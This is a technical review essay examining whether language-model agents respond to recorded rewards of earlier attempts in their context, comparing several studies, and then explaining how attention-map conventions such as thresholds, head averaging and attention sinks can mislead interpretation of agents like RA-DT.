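Small language models can become more likely to make a tool call after seeing it fail, so a recorded action may influence an agent regardless of its outcome. An agent that repeats good attempts may be responding to their rewards, but it would also repeat them if its memory contained little else, or if they resembled what it would have done anyway. To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to keep the attempt fixed and change only its recorded reward. Two groups have done this with language models, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

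### Random rewards change where a model attends

*Reward Is Enough* introduces a method in which a language model attempts one task many times, and each new prompt contains its earlier attempts with their rewards. To test whether the attention heads of one such model, Qwen3-32B, respond to the rewards, the researchers took 100 creative-writing tasks with five earlier attempts each and gave every attempt a reward of 1 or 10 at random. They then measured how much attention each head gave to the words of each attempt, and subtracted the attention it gave the same words when all five rewards were 1.

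With real rewards, a head might attend to highly rated stories because of their style or length rather than their rewards. Random rewards have no systematic connection to style or length, so a consistent difference in attention must come from the rewards themselves.

Of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers, 597 had attention that correlated significantly with the reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these 597 heads, 249 gave more attention to attempts marked 10 and 348 to attempts marked 1. These heads were more common in the earlier of the 32 layers, and most of those in the layers closest to the output favoured low-reward attempts.

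The method places each reward after its attempt, and a token in a language model can attend only to earlier tokens, so the representations of an attempt's words can't contain information about its reward. A later token has to attend to the rewards first and then use that information to attend back to the words. A head that simply responds to the number 10 therefore can't explain the effect.

The count shows how widespread the effect is, but not how strong. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of only about 0.09 is significant, even though the reward then accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in a head's attention.

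*Reward Is Enough* compares the two kinds of head to classical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from both successes and failures. But the experiment measured attention, not the model's output, so it doesn't show that the model copied successes or avoided failures. The researchers could have checked this with their existing prompts by comparing the probability the model assigned to an attempt when it was marked 1 and when it was marked 10.

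### What happens without rewards

The same researchers also tested whether rewards affect performance. They used three tasks: the Game of 24, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24; creative writing; and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. In one test they set every reward to zero. In another they removed the rewards and told the model each time to give a response completely different from its earlier ones. Performance dropped without the real rewards. The second version did significantly worse than the full method, even when the researchers scored each run by its best response so far.

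The second version omits the rewards and also includes an instruction not to repeat any step. A model one step away from solving the Game of 24 therefore has to abandon that solution. A lower score may be due to this instruction rather than the missing rewards.

Setting the rewards to zero is a cleaner test, but it also marks every attempt as a failure. The model may have done worse because it could no longer tell good attempts from bad ones, or because it moved away from good attempts. Either way, the rewards affected its responses.

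In another test, GPT-4.1 mini was given only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent tries scored 0.44, and two methods in which the model criticised its own work scored 0.45 and 0.46. When the prompt included earlier attempts and their rewards, the score kept rising over 200 rounds, to 0.59.

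This is fairly good evidence that the rewards helped, since the model had no other source of information about the real wording. However, the measure doesn't penalise length, so abstracts that grew longer from round to round would also have scored higher. A run with randomly shuffled rewards would show how much of the gain depended on the rewards being correct.

### Wrong rewards hardly slow improvement

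Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested incorrect rewards in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They ran Qwen-3.5-9B on 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld and two collections of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The reward for a program was the share of tests it passed. The model made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, with up to ten earlier attempts in the prompt. Some prompts showed the true rewards. In others, the researchers flipped the rewards so that the best attempt had the lowest, replaced them with random ones, or left them out.

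With flipped rewards, the model did much better on every benchmark than it did without earlier attempts, and its results were closer to those with true rewards. If it had learned from rewards as a reinforcement-learning algorithm does, flipping them should have made it do no better than without earlier attempts, or even worse. Flipping the rewards lowered performance slightly on the programming problems. Random or missing rewards made no clear difference.

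However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. On HumanEval+, true rewards improved the final score by 0.037 on average compared with no rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.056 to 0.130, and an improvement of 0.13 would be useful.

In this experiment, changing the rewards can also change later attempts and therefore the contents of the memory. Kwon and colleagues removed that complication by giving six models the same five attempts under each set of rewards. They counted a task as reward-sensitive if the model did better with true rewards than with random rewards, flipped rewards, or no attempts. Only 14 of 360 combinations of model and task met this definition. In another 133, the attempts helped, but true rewards weren't better than both random and flipped rewards. In the remaining 213, the attempts didn't help.

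The low count partly reflects how the categories are defined, so it is weaker evidence against rewards than it seems. Attempts with true rewards helped in 147 cases. If rewards had no effect and scores were never tied, true rewards would still beat both alternatives by chance in about a third of those cases, or roughly 49. A count of 14 therefore suggests many ties, perhaps because the model solved the same problems under all three conditions. Such problems provide no evidence about whether rewards matter. In the earlier experiment with a growing memory, half of the improvement on MBPP+ did come from reward-sensitive tasks.

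The details of an attempt also mattered little. On MBPP+, the model's average score was 0.245 with its own earlier programs in the prompt and 0.242 after the researchers inserted a random token into each program to break it. The score fell to 0.122 when the prompt contained programs for a different problem. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model needs real attempts at the right task, but that those attempts needn't be correct.

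The ScienceWorld result supports this less well. Shuffling the steps of earlier attempts did no harm there, but intact attempts had been no more useful than attempts at a different task, with average scores of −42.2 and −43.0. If the intact attempts weren't helping, shuffling them could do little harm.

### How strongly one attempt attracts repetition

Overall scores don't show which attempts a model copies. For that, Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts at a programming problem in the prompt and measured how much more likely the model became to produce one of them because it was there:

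$$\Delta_{\text{LOO}}(\tau) = \log P(\tau \mid q, M) - \log P(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\})$$

Here τ is the attempt, q is the problem and M is the set of ten attempts. The measure is called leave-one-out because the second term leaves τ out of the set. The researchers averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens of the attempt. A value of zero means showing the attempt made no difference.

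Without rewards in the prompt, the value was 0.416 for the worst attempt and 0.162 for the best. A value of 0.416 means that showing the attempt multiplied the probability of each of its tokens by about 1.5 on average. The worst attempt probably gained more because it was less like what the model would have written without seeing it.

Adding true rewards lowered the value for the worst attempt to 0.360, and marking that attempt as the best raised it to 0.474. Compared with no reward, a label moved the value by at most 0.058, or 14 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt at all. The difference between a low and a high label was 0.114, or 27 per cent of that effect. Both changes are in the direction one would expect if the model favours rewarded attempts.

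The researchers also counted how often the model reproduced the best or worst attempt, ignoring superficial differences in the code. The table gives these counts as percentages of the programs the model wrote.

| What the model reads | Best attempt repeated | Worst attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Ten attempts without rewards | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Ten attempts with true rewards | 3.0 | 2.5 |
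| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| True rewards, with this attempt placed last | 13.2 | 3.2 |
| True rewards, with five extra copies of this attempt | 22.8 | 3.5 |
| True rewards, with a short written thought before the answer | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Written reflections in place of the attempts | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The worst attempt provides the clearest evidence that the model did not avoid failures. The model produced that program more than three times as often when it saw the attempt and its low reward as when it saw no attempts. Setting all ten rewards to zero reduced copying only slightly. The share of programs that matched any of the ten attempts fell from 30.5 to about 27 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when the model saw no attempts. Instructing the model not to imitate the failures left the share at about 30 per cent.

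For the best attempt, the reward seems to matter more than Kwon and colleagues suggest. Showing the attempt without a reward raised its rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true reward raised it by another 1.2. Most of the increase disappeared when the attempt was marked as the worst. These differences are small, though. The researchers sampled 500 programs per condition, and if that total covers all the problems, one percentage point is only five programs. Their appendix also gives different rates for the same conditions, including 2.4% instead of 1.6% for the best attempt with a flipped reward and 14.9% instead of 13.2% for the best attempt in last place.

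The effect of position is too large for such discrepancies to matter. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt more than quadrupled its copying rate. Moving the worst attempt to the end, or adding copies of it, had little effect. This counts against Kwon and colleagues' view that the first result is evidence that position matters more than reward. Position and repetition mainly help an attempt that is good, is marked as good, or both. Putting the best attempt last with a low recorded reward would help show which. If its copying rate stayed near 13 per cent, the recorded reward would not be the reason.

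When the model wrote a short thought before its answer, it repeated the best attempt almost twice as often and the worst about half as often. It may have used the rewards in its reasoning, or found the errors in the code without them. Repeating this test with flipped rewards would distinguish these explanations.

### How far the two studies conflict

The result on attention heads is compatible with Kwon and colleagues' findings. Rewards can change attention in hundreds of heads and still have a small effect on the answer, especially if some heads attend more to high-reward attempts and others to low-reward ones. The two groups do disagree about performance without correct rewards, but they tested it under quite different conditions.

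| | *Reward Is Enough* | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the main reward tests | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B, with five others in one test |
| Tasks | Game of 24, creative writing, ScienceWorld | HumanEval+, MBPP+, ScienceWorld |
| Earlier attempts in the prompt | As many as fit | Up to ten |
| Instruction | Try something new, or aim for a higher reward | In programming, solve the problem; in ScienceWorld, imitate high returns and avoid low ones |
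| Change to the rewards | Set to zero or removed | Flipped, randomised or removed |

In the Game of 24, the model receives a separate reward for each step of its solution, so it can see where an attempt went wrong. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, a program gets a single score for the whole attempt. A pass rate of 0.4 doesn't show which line to change, and a capable model may learn more from the code than from the score.

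ScienceWorld is the only task that both groups used. Kwon and colleagues told the model to imitate high-return attempts and avoid repeating low-return behaviour, so a missing instruction can't explain why the rewards had so little effect. But their model had to reply with a single action and no explanation, and it performed poorly. In their tests with fixed sets of attempts, its average score was always below −30, because a serious mistake can lower the score by 100 points. In the other study, GPT-4.1 mini reached an average best score of 88 out of 100. An agent that nearly always fails has few good attempts to copy, so correct labels can't help it much.

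The form of the reward may matter too. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the words hurt performance more than flipping the numbers had. The model evidently had some ability to respond to outcomes that the numerical test didn't reveal.

Larger models may also respond more to rewards. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested models on problems with ten possible actions, each with an unknown average reward. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its context, even if the reward was low, and became more certain of it with every repetition. The 27-billion-parameter version largely avoided this, but it favoured the action with the best reward among the few it had tried, and so explored too little.

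Recorded rewards did influence which action the larger Gemma model repeated. The open-weight models in Kwon and colleagues' experiments have only 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers note that they tested none above 100 billion. Their results are good evidence that small models copy failed attempts they see, but weak evidence about the most capable current models, which neither group tested.

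### Agents that follow whatever they retrieve

Many language-model agents store their attempts without any reward. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* studied three of them, which ran mainly on GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. For each new task, the agent retrieved similar past tasks and its outputs for them. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, which the paper calls experience-following.

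Such an agent has no label marking a stored attempt as failed, so its success depends on what enters the memory. The researchers compared a fixed memory of examples with one that stored every new attempt and one that stored only attempts that passed a check against the correct answer. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Agent | Fixed memory | Stores every attempt | Stores only checked attempts |
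|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 38.9 |
| Driving | 40.5 | 32.5 | 50.9 |
| Network attacks | 60.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 |

Storing everything made two of the agents clearly worse than adding no new records. To test whether errors in the records were responsible, the researchers kept the driving agent's retrieved examples the same but replaced its own stored paths with correct ones. The agent immediately did better, and for the memory that stored everything, the advantage grew over time. Because this intervention changed only the contents of the records, it shows that errors in the agent's stored paths were causing later errors.

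Like RA-DT, the driving agent retrieves one record at a time. With checked attempts, it improved steadily although it never saw a reward. RA-DT's search has an effect similar to checking because it favours records with high returns. RA-DT could therefore improve from one episode to the next by copying the retrieved record, even if its network ignored every reward in it. Its rising scores don't show that the network uses those rewards.

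Agents can benefit from a memory that includes failed attempts. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, gave agents a memory of past attempts and their outcomes. In all nine combinations of three benchmarks and three language models, agents with this memory succeeded more often on new tasks than agents with no memory. On ScienceWorld, for example, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate rose from 27.2 to 43.8 per cent.

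Results improved further, again in all nine cases, when the agent could turn retrieved attempts into written guidance for the current task and discard it afterwards. On the same ScienceWorld tasks, this raised the success rate to 52.6 per cent. The agent chose among four ways of using its memory. One was to analyse failed attempts and write advice on what to avoid, using a successful attempt for contrast where one was available. Because the agent could also use the other three, the gain can't be credited to the warnings alone.

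Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that written warnings might work better than raw failures because a warning can describe a mistake without providing a complete program to copy. When they replaced the ten attempts with the model's written reflections on them, the model repeated the worst attempt in 0.5 per cent of cases, slightly less than the 0.7 per cent when it had no record.

Written advice can also mislead the agent, so Wang and colleagues discard it. A mistaken rule can lead to bad actions, and the agent may later derive the same rule again from the records of those actions, which remain even if the rule is deleted. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, but associations alone don't prove that one caused the other.

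### What RA-DT can learn by predicting actions

Kwon and colleagues exclude the Decision Transformer family from their conclusions because its training explicitly teaches a network to use rewards. RA-DT belongs to that family. However, the desired return that controls its behaviour is in the agent's current attempt, and the returns in the retrieved record pass through separate embedding layers. A network could therefore respond strongly to the desired return and hardly at all to the retrieved returns.

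In their discussion, Schmied and colleagues write that agents trained to predict the next recorded action "cannot learn to infer the utility of an action" and so can't distinguish good examples from bad ones. They expect such agents to copy, and to repeat poor actions, and suggest training an additional network to estimate each action's value. These doubts are hard to reconcile with their claim that RA-DT avoids low-reward routes after reading a failed record.

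The criticism seems too strong for Dark-Room. What follows is an inference from how the training works, since Schmied and colleagues didn't test it. During training, the score for choosing a record favours pieces with the same goal as the current attempt, however good or bad either of them was. If m is the record, x is the current attempt including its return, and g is a possible goal, a network that predicts actions as well as possible should come close to

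$$P(a \mid x, m) = \sum_g P(a \mid x, g)\,P(g \mid x, m)$$

A recorded reward at (4,6) means that cell is the only possible goal, so an agent that succeeds in the current attempt will almost certainly go there. A recorded visit to a cell without a reward rules out that cell as the goal. The network can therefore learn to use both kinds of record without estimating the value of an action.

In an extreme case, a failed attempt could walk from (0,0) to (3,0) and then through every cell whose first coordinate is 3 or more, which takes only 72 moves. An agent at (2,3) that reads this record can rule out, as the goal, all 70 cells that a move to the right would bring closer. Successful attempts with the same goal would hardly ever move right from there, so a network trained on such pairs should learn not to either. This would be avoidance, because the lack of rewards in the record would cause the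 change.

An agent can learn much less about the goal from most failures. For example, a failed direct walk to (9,5) passes through 15 cells, including the start. An ideal agent that reads this record still has 85 possible goals, so it should change few of its moves.

This lesson also requires enough training pairs in which a successful current attempt accompanies a failed record. Similarity search makes such pairs less likely, because a successful attempt spends most of its steps on the goal and the most similar pieces come from other attempts that did the same. Two of the training measures may help. Discarding near-duplicates probably removed many of these successful matches, and Schmied and colleagues found it the most important of their three measures against excessive copying. Randomly replacing records in the first ten steps would also sometimes supply a failure from early in the PPO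 agent's training. If most of the useful pairs came from these replacements, RA-DT would have learned avoidance mainly for its opening moves.

Schmied and colleagues also tried choosing training records by their return, or by whether they came from an earlier stage of the PPO agent's training than the current attempt. The second method should often pair an attempt with a worse record. Neither method did as well as choosing by task. This is only weak evidence against the inference, because these methods don't favour records with the same goal, and a record with a different goal is misleading.

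The trained agent falls short of the ideal in at least some episodes. Besides the walk between (0,2) and (0,4), Schmied and colleagues show an agent that moves back and forth between (3,9) and (4,9) until the episode ends, even though one unrewarded visit to each cell gave it enough information to rule out both.

These repetitions are called delusions, a term from earlier work on sequence models. They probably arise partly from the training data. A PPO agent trained on a single goal eventually learns to reach it, so its moves are good evidence of where the goal is. RA-DT learns from this data to treat recorded moves as evidence, but when it acts, the moves in its current attempt are its own guesses. A mistaken move to the right then makes another move to the right seem more likely to be correct.

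The loops arise within the current attempt, so they don't prove that RA-DT ignores failed records in its memory, but the memory could make them worse. Before the first success, every stored episode has a return of zero, and the agent selects which one to read by similarity alone. An agent that wanders back to (3,9) may well retrieve the record of its earlier loop there. If it follows retrieved records as the driving agent does, it could repeat the loop in the next episode.

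Kwon and colleagues' method would be easy to apply to RA-DT. A researcher could give it an optimal record for the goal at (4,6) with the true rewards and returns, and then the same record with both set to zero. If the agent walks to (4,6) in both cases, the rewards aren't why it copies. It could have found the goal from the states alone, because a recorded agent that stays in one cell for 90 steps reveals the goal's location.

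## How the making of an attention map can mislead

A published attention map shows only some of the attention weights, and the choice of which to show affects what readers conclude about the agent. For example, RA-DT may use 90 recorded states from the same cell to find the goal while its attention map highlights only one of them.

### Weights below the threshold

Schmied and colleagues don't specify the threshold below which they hide weights. Suppose that three of the 400 weights in a row are 0.13 each and the other 397 are equal. The three large weights add up to 0.39 and the others to 0.61, or about 0.0015 each. Almost any threshold that makes the map readable will hide the small weights, so the reader will see three bright cells but not the other 61 per cent of the attention.

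This matters most when many of the hidden tokens have the same content. If one of the three bright tokens is the last state of an optimal record, the other 89 states at the goal have a combined weight of about 0.137. The head then gets slightly more of its information about the goal from those 89 tokens, which the map leaves blank, than from the bright one.

Esslinger and colleagues report removing weights below 0.2 from the attention maps of their Deep Transformer Q-Network. The weights in each row sum to 1, so at most five can remain visible, although the agent reads up to 50 observations. Each observation can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so each of the first five rows has at most five weights, at least one of which must be 0.2 or more. The start of an episode will therefore always look focused, while a later row can be blank.

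The main finding still holds despite this problem, because the beacon's weight stayed above 0.2 in later rows, where equal weights could be as low as 0.02. But the map can't show that the agent ignored the other observations.

A threshold can also exaggerate changes over time. If the threshold is 0.10, a token whose weight falls from 0.11 to 0.09 disappears from the map. Printing the share of attention weight hidden by the threshold beside each row would help, as would adding up the weights of tokens with the same content, such as all the states at the goal.

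### Choosing a head and a layer

Schmied and colleagues don't say which of RA-DT's 32 cross-attention maps they show for each move, or whether they combined several. Esslinger and colleagues, whose network has two layers of eight heads, also don't say.

Averaging over heads avoids having to choose one, but it can hide heads that respond to the record in opposite ways. The table gives invented weights on the last return-to-go for the eight heads of one layer.

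| Head | Failed record | Successful record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Each of the other six | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of all eight | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Heads A and B respond strongly to the outcome, but the average is the same for both records. RA-DT's published maps have high weights on the last state and return-to-go whether the recorded attempt succeeded or failed. If those maps are averages, the averaging may hide heads that distinguish success from failure. If they come from a single head, the other 31 may behave differently.

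Averaging across heads can also hide an important head. If one head gives a token a weight of 0.8 and the other 31 give it 0.0025, the average is about 0.027, and a threshold of 0.05 would remove the token from the map. Showing the highest weight from any head would keep the token visible, but with 32 heads, many tokens may then look important.

Elawady and colleagues drew ReLIC's attention patterns separately, which is better than averaging them. If they had averaged a head that reads only the current episode with one that reads only earlier episodes, the map would have looked like a head that reads both. For RA-DT, 32 small maps would fit on a page. A researcher who wants to enlarge one should choose it by a rule that doesn't depend on how the map looks, such as picking the head that changes the agent's move most when switched off.

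### Tokens that absorb leftover weight

An attention head must distribute all of its weight across tokens, even when none of them is useful. In many transformers, most of the weight then goes to an attention sink, a token that contributes little to the output.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax transformers can't solve some tasks without an attention sink. In the paper's task, each sequence starts with a marker that has no content. When a trigger token appears, the network must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker. At every other position, it must output zero.

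To output zero until the trigger appears, a one-layer network must put nearly all its attention weight on the marker. If it gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens instead, its value matrix would have to map them to nearly zero, and the network couldn't then output their average when the trigger appeared. In a deeper network, at least one layer must put nearly all its weight on the marker at some position. Ran-Milo also showed that a form of attention whose weights needn't sum to one can solve the task with no weight on the marker.

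The cause of sinks varies between models. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces them to the averaging of value vectors, which reduces the variance of later tokens but not of the first. Adding a normalisation step reduced the sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that no single part of the mechanism behind GPT-2's sinks is essential to sinks in general, since other models have sinks without that part.

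Training also affects attention sinks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models trained with a marker at the start of every text lose the sink when the marker is removed. Models trained without one form a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first.

In networks whose tokens can also attend to later ones, the sink can be a token other than the first. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the first token received the most attention in less than 0.1 per cent of cases. A researcher therefore has to measure attention to find the sink.

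The closest parallel to RA-DT is a translation model, because it also uses cross-attention. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, analysed translations of 1,000 English sentences into each of four African languages. The token marking the end of the English sentence received 78 to 87 per cent of the cross-attention, and the words received only 9 to 17 per cent. The paper later gives the words' share as 30 to 35 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the words received less than half of the attention on either figure.

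Mutisya and Mugane recommend removing such tokens from the map and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one. They point out that averaging makes the problem worse, because the end token is in every sentence and dominates the result. But rescaling can inflate small weights. If a sink has a weight of 0.97 and a recorded action has 0.02, removing the sink and rescaling raises the action's weight to 0.67, although the head gave it almost no attention. A filtered map should therefore show how much weight the researcher removed.

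### Weighting attention by value size

A better way to identify a sink is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector the head would write if it read only that token:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\lVert x_j W_V W_O \rVert$$

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the last recorded state, whose vector has a length of 0.05, and a weight of 0.2 to a recorded action, whose vector has a length of 1. Multiplying weight by length gives 0.03 for the state and 0.20 for the action. An ordinary map, which shows only the weights, would highlight the state, while a map of the products would highlight the action.

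In language models, the sink's value vector is often close to zero, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) shows the attention weights, the sizes of the value vectors and the product of the two side by side for one BERT head. It also reports that high weights and small value vectors can reinforce each other.

A token with little content and a high attention weight can still affect the computation. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a two-layer network in which a separator token receives all the attention of the tokens after it and writes a large "tag" into each of them. The second layer uses these tags to calculate an average. A researcher who removed the separator from the map as a sink would miss an essential part of the mechanism.

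Researchers have also drawn conclusions about sinks from the attention maps of models that control robots. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) found a very high attention weight on the first word token of an instruction in π0.5, which controls robots from images and language. The paper considered the token largely redundant and inferred that the visual tokens already contained most of the instruction's meaning, but the map alone can't confirm this inference.

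In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier claim that the first and last action tokens are sinks. They studied the same model, which plans 50 actions at a time, in simulated household tasks. Together, the two tokens received 5.4 per cent of the attention on action tokens, compared with 4 per cent if the weights were equal.

The small excess of attention on the two tokens at the ends of the plan came from their positions. When Zheng and colleagues gave the two extreme position codes to tokens in the middle of the plan, the excess in the first layer moved to those tokens. The end tokens weren't attention sinks in the usual sense, because their vectors were about as long as those of other action tokens.

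Zheng and colleagues then changed the value vectors but kept the attention weights fixed, whereas masking one token increases the weights of the others. Setting the end tokens' values to zero changed the success rate by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing them with vectors from another scene, rescaled to the original length, lowered success by 3 to 7 points. Doing the same to two comparison tokens near the start of the plan lowered it by 28 points. Part of that difference arises because the robot carries out only the first five actions before it plans again. Both comparison tokens were among those five, but the last action token was not.

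A token that looks like an attention sink can still affect what an agent does. The marker at the start of the input had a high attention weight and a small value, as sinks do, yet setting its value to zero raised the success rate by 13 points in one run and 6 in another.

### Could the last token of a record be a sink?

The end of RA-DT's retrieved record is a plausible place for a sink, since it has high weights in both published cases. The returns-to-go also give reason to suspect one. If a record runs to the end of an episode, its last return-to-go is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The first return-to-go indicates the outcome much more clearly, since it is 90 in an optimal record for (4,6) and 0 in a failed one. High weight on the last return-to-go may therefore have more to do with its position than its content.

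The last state is easier to explain, because in a successful record it gives the goal's coordinates. Schmied and colleagues also report no high weights on the action and reward that follow it, before the last return-to-go. If a head simply attended to the end of the record, all four tokens would probably have high weights. However, each type of token has its own embedding layer, so a head could learn to use a particular type at a particular position as a sink.

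These weights drop once the agent reaches the goal, which is the best evidence against a sink. The head has less to read at that point, so a sink should gain weight. The lost weight must have gone to other tokens in the record, but the threshold would hide it if it spread thinly across them.

This evidence would be stronger if Schmied and colleagues had kept the record fixed. Retrieval may have switched to a different record at timestep 10, which could also have changed the attention weights.

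Zheng and colleagues' replacement test would be more useful here than setting the value to zero. If the last state's value were zero, the agent could still get the goal's coordinates from the other 89 states, so an unchanged move would prove little. A researcher could instead replace the value with that of a state at (9,5), without changing any weights. If the last state has a weight of 0.6, the false location would dominate the head's output. If the agent then turned towards (9,5), it would clearly be using that token.

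Another option is to build the agent so that leftover weight has somewhere to go. ReLIC does this with its learned key and value. In the simplest form Elawady and colleagues tested, the network adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If three tokens all have a score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33. With an extra 1 in the denominator, each gets about 0.007, and the map correctly shows that the head read almost nothing.

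In a set of small simulated homes, ReLIC's success rate reached 90 per cent after 200 million training steps with the learned key and value, and stayed below 40 per cent without them. They made no important difference in Dark-Room, so adding them to RA-DT might not raise its score, but it would make its maps easier to interpret. However, a researcher would have to train a new network, and the new network's maps wouldn't necessarily explain the old one.

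### Position and similarity

The high attention weight on a recorded state similar to the agent's current one is partly a result of retrieval. The search favours similar records, so the context will often contain such a state.

When the agent is near the goal, a match is very likely even by chance. Suppose the agent is at (4,5), one move from the goal, and reads an optimal record. At least 90 of the record's 100 states are within one move of the agent, so a head that attended to recorded states at random would land on a similar one at least 90% of the time.

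To test whether a head attends to matching states, a researcher could keep the record fixed and move the agent to another cell. If it does, the weight should move to a different recorded state. The researcher could also compare the weight on matching states with the weight they would receive if all weights were equal.

Position alone can also produce a pattern. *Conversational Topic Recommendation in Counseling and Psychotherapy* (Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf, 2024) trained a Decision Transformer to recommend the next topic in a counselling session. The states were exchanges between patient and therapist, the actions were eight topics, and the rewards were estimates of how well patient and therapist were working together. The network had three layers with one head each, so the researchers didn't have to choose a head. They combined the last layer's weights and found them generally concentrated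 on earlier positions.

They also found that a context of 15 exchanges mostly worked better than one of 20. From the two results, they inferred that the conversation might have a key starting point.

Much simpler explanations are possible. In a Decision Transformer, each position can read only itself and earlier positions. Suppose each of 20 exchanges is one token and every row spreads its attention equally over the positions it can read. The first position then receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/20, or about 3.6 out of a total of 20, which is 18 per cent, while the last receives 0.25 per cent. Averaging only over the rows that can read each position reduces the difference, but the first still averages 0.18 and the last 0.05. How much this affects the counselling result depends on how Gunal and colleagues combined the rows, which they don't explain in detail.

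The first exchange may also be a sink. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found sinks on the first token in networks of this kind, even when position carried no information in the data. The result for shorter contexts also supports this. If the earliest five of the 20 exchanges had been especially useful, a network limited to 15, which can't read those five, should have done worse, but it didn't.

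RA-DT's cross-attention doesn't have this problem if every token of the current attempt can attend to the whole record. For agents that read their own history, a fair baseline is a map with equal weights under the same restriction.

### Hand-picked examples

Schmied and colleagues don't say how they chose their two examples, which share a single goal. Their three trained networks made 240,000 moves on the 20 held-out goals alone, over 40 episodes each. Even if only one map in ten happened to fit a particular story, a researcher who looked at 20 maps would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that fits.

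This is an old problem in reinforcement learning. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter to a network. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. Nine relied on attention, and none of those had been tested.

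Atrey and colleagues tested some claims of their own on agents that play Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A map highlighted a gap in the brick wall, which seemed to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. When they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the tunnel. The original map may have been right about that one frame, but it didn't support a general claim about tunnels.

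In another game, Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen. When Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, the agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the highlighting stayed much the same. Similar maps can therefore accompany quite different behaviour. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but can't explain its behaviour on their own.

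None of the maps in these experiments showed transformer attention weights, so the results don't apply directly to RA-DT. But researchers can still state claims about RA-DT in the recommended way, by naming what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should follow. For example, they might claim that high weight on the last state and return-to-go means the agent has learned to check whether an attempt ended on the goal, and will therefore go to that state only if the return is positive. They could test this with goals at (1,2) and (8,9) as well as (4,6), and reject the claim if the agent went to the same place whatever the return.

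Later work replaces individual examples with measurements. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up saliency over whole objects, such as the ball or paddle, and average it over a fixed set of inputs. They repeat this during training with the same inputs, so any change in the profile must come from the network. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, check the results with other saliency methods and relate the profiles to behaviour. Their "attention" is mostly a measure of relevance traced back from the output, but the method would work with attention weights.

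*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) tracked attention weights during training, averaged over a whole dataset. Its transformer had one layer and one head, so there was only one map to draw. With ordinary supervised training, the weight on the plan's target peaked early and then declined, though it remained the largest. With two reinforcement-learning methods, it kept rising, ending above 95 per cent in one of them. A map of the finished network alone would not have shown whether the weight had risen or fallen during training.

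For RA-DT, a researcher could group the 400 tokens of a record into the last state, the last return-to-go, states that match the agent's current state, the actions taken in those states, and everything else. Schmied and colleagues tested their networks every 25,000 training steps, so measuring attention on the same schedule would give four attention profiles for each network. If the weight on returns-to-go rose well before the agent improved, or only afterwards, it would be harder to argue that reading them caused the improvement.

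### What a published map should state

Anyone who publishes an attention map of an agent should report:

- which layer and head it shows, or how the researchers combined several;
- the threshold, and how much of each row's weight falls below it;
- how many tokens each row covers, and what weight each would have if all were equal;
- the size of the value vectors behind the highlighted weights;
- how the agent obtained the record, and whether the record changed between maps;
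- how many decisions the researchers examined, and how they chose the ones they show;
- the average pattern across goals, episodes and separately trained networks;
- what intervention would prove the interpretation wrong, and the result if anyone has tried it.
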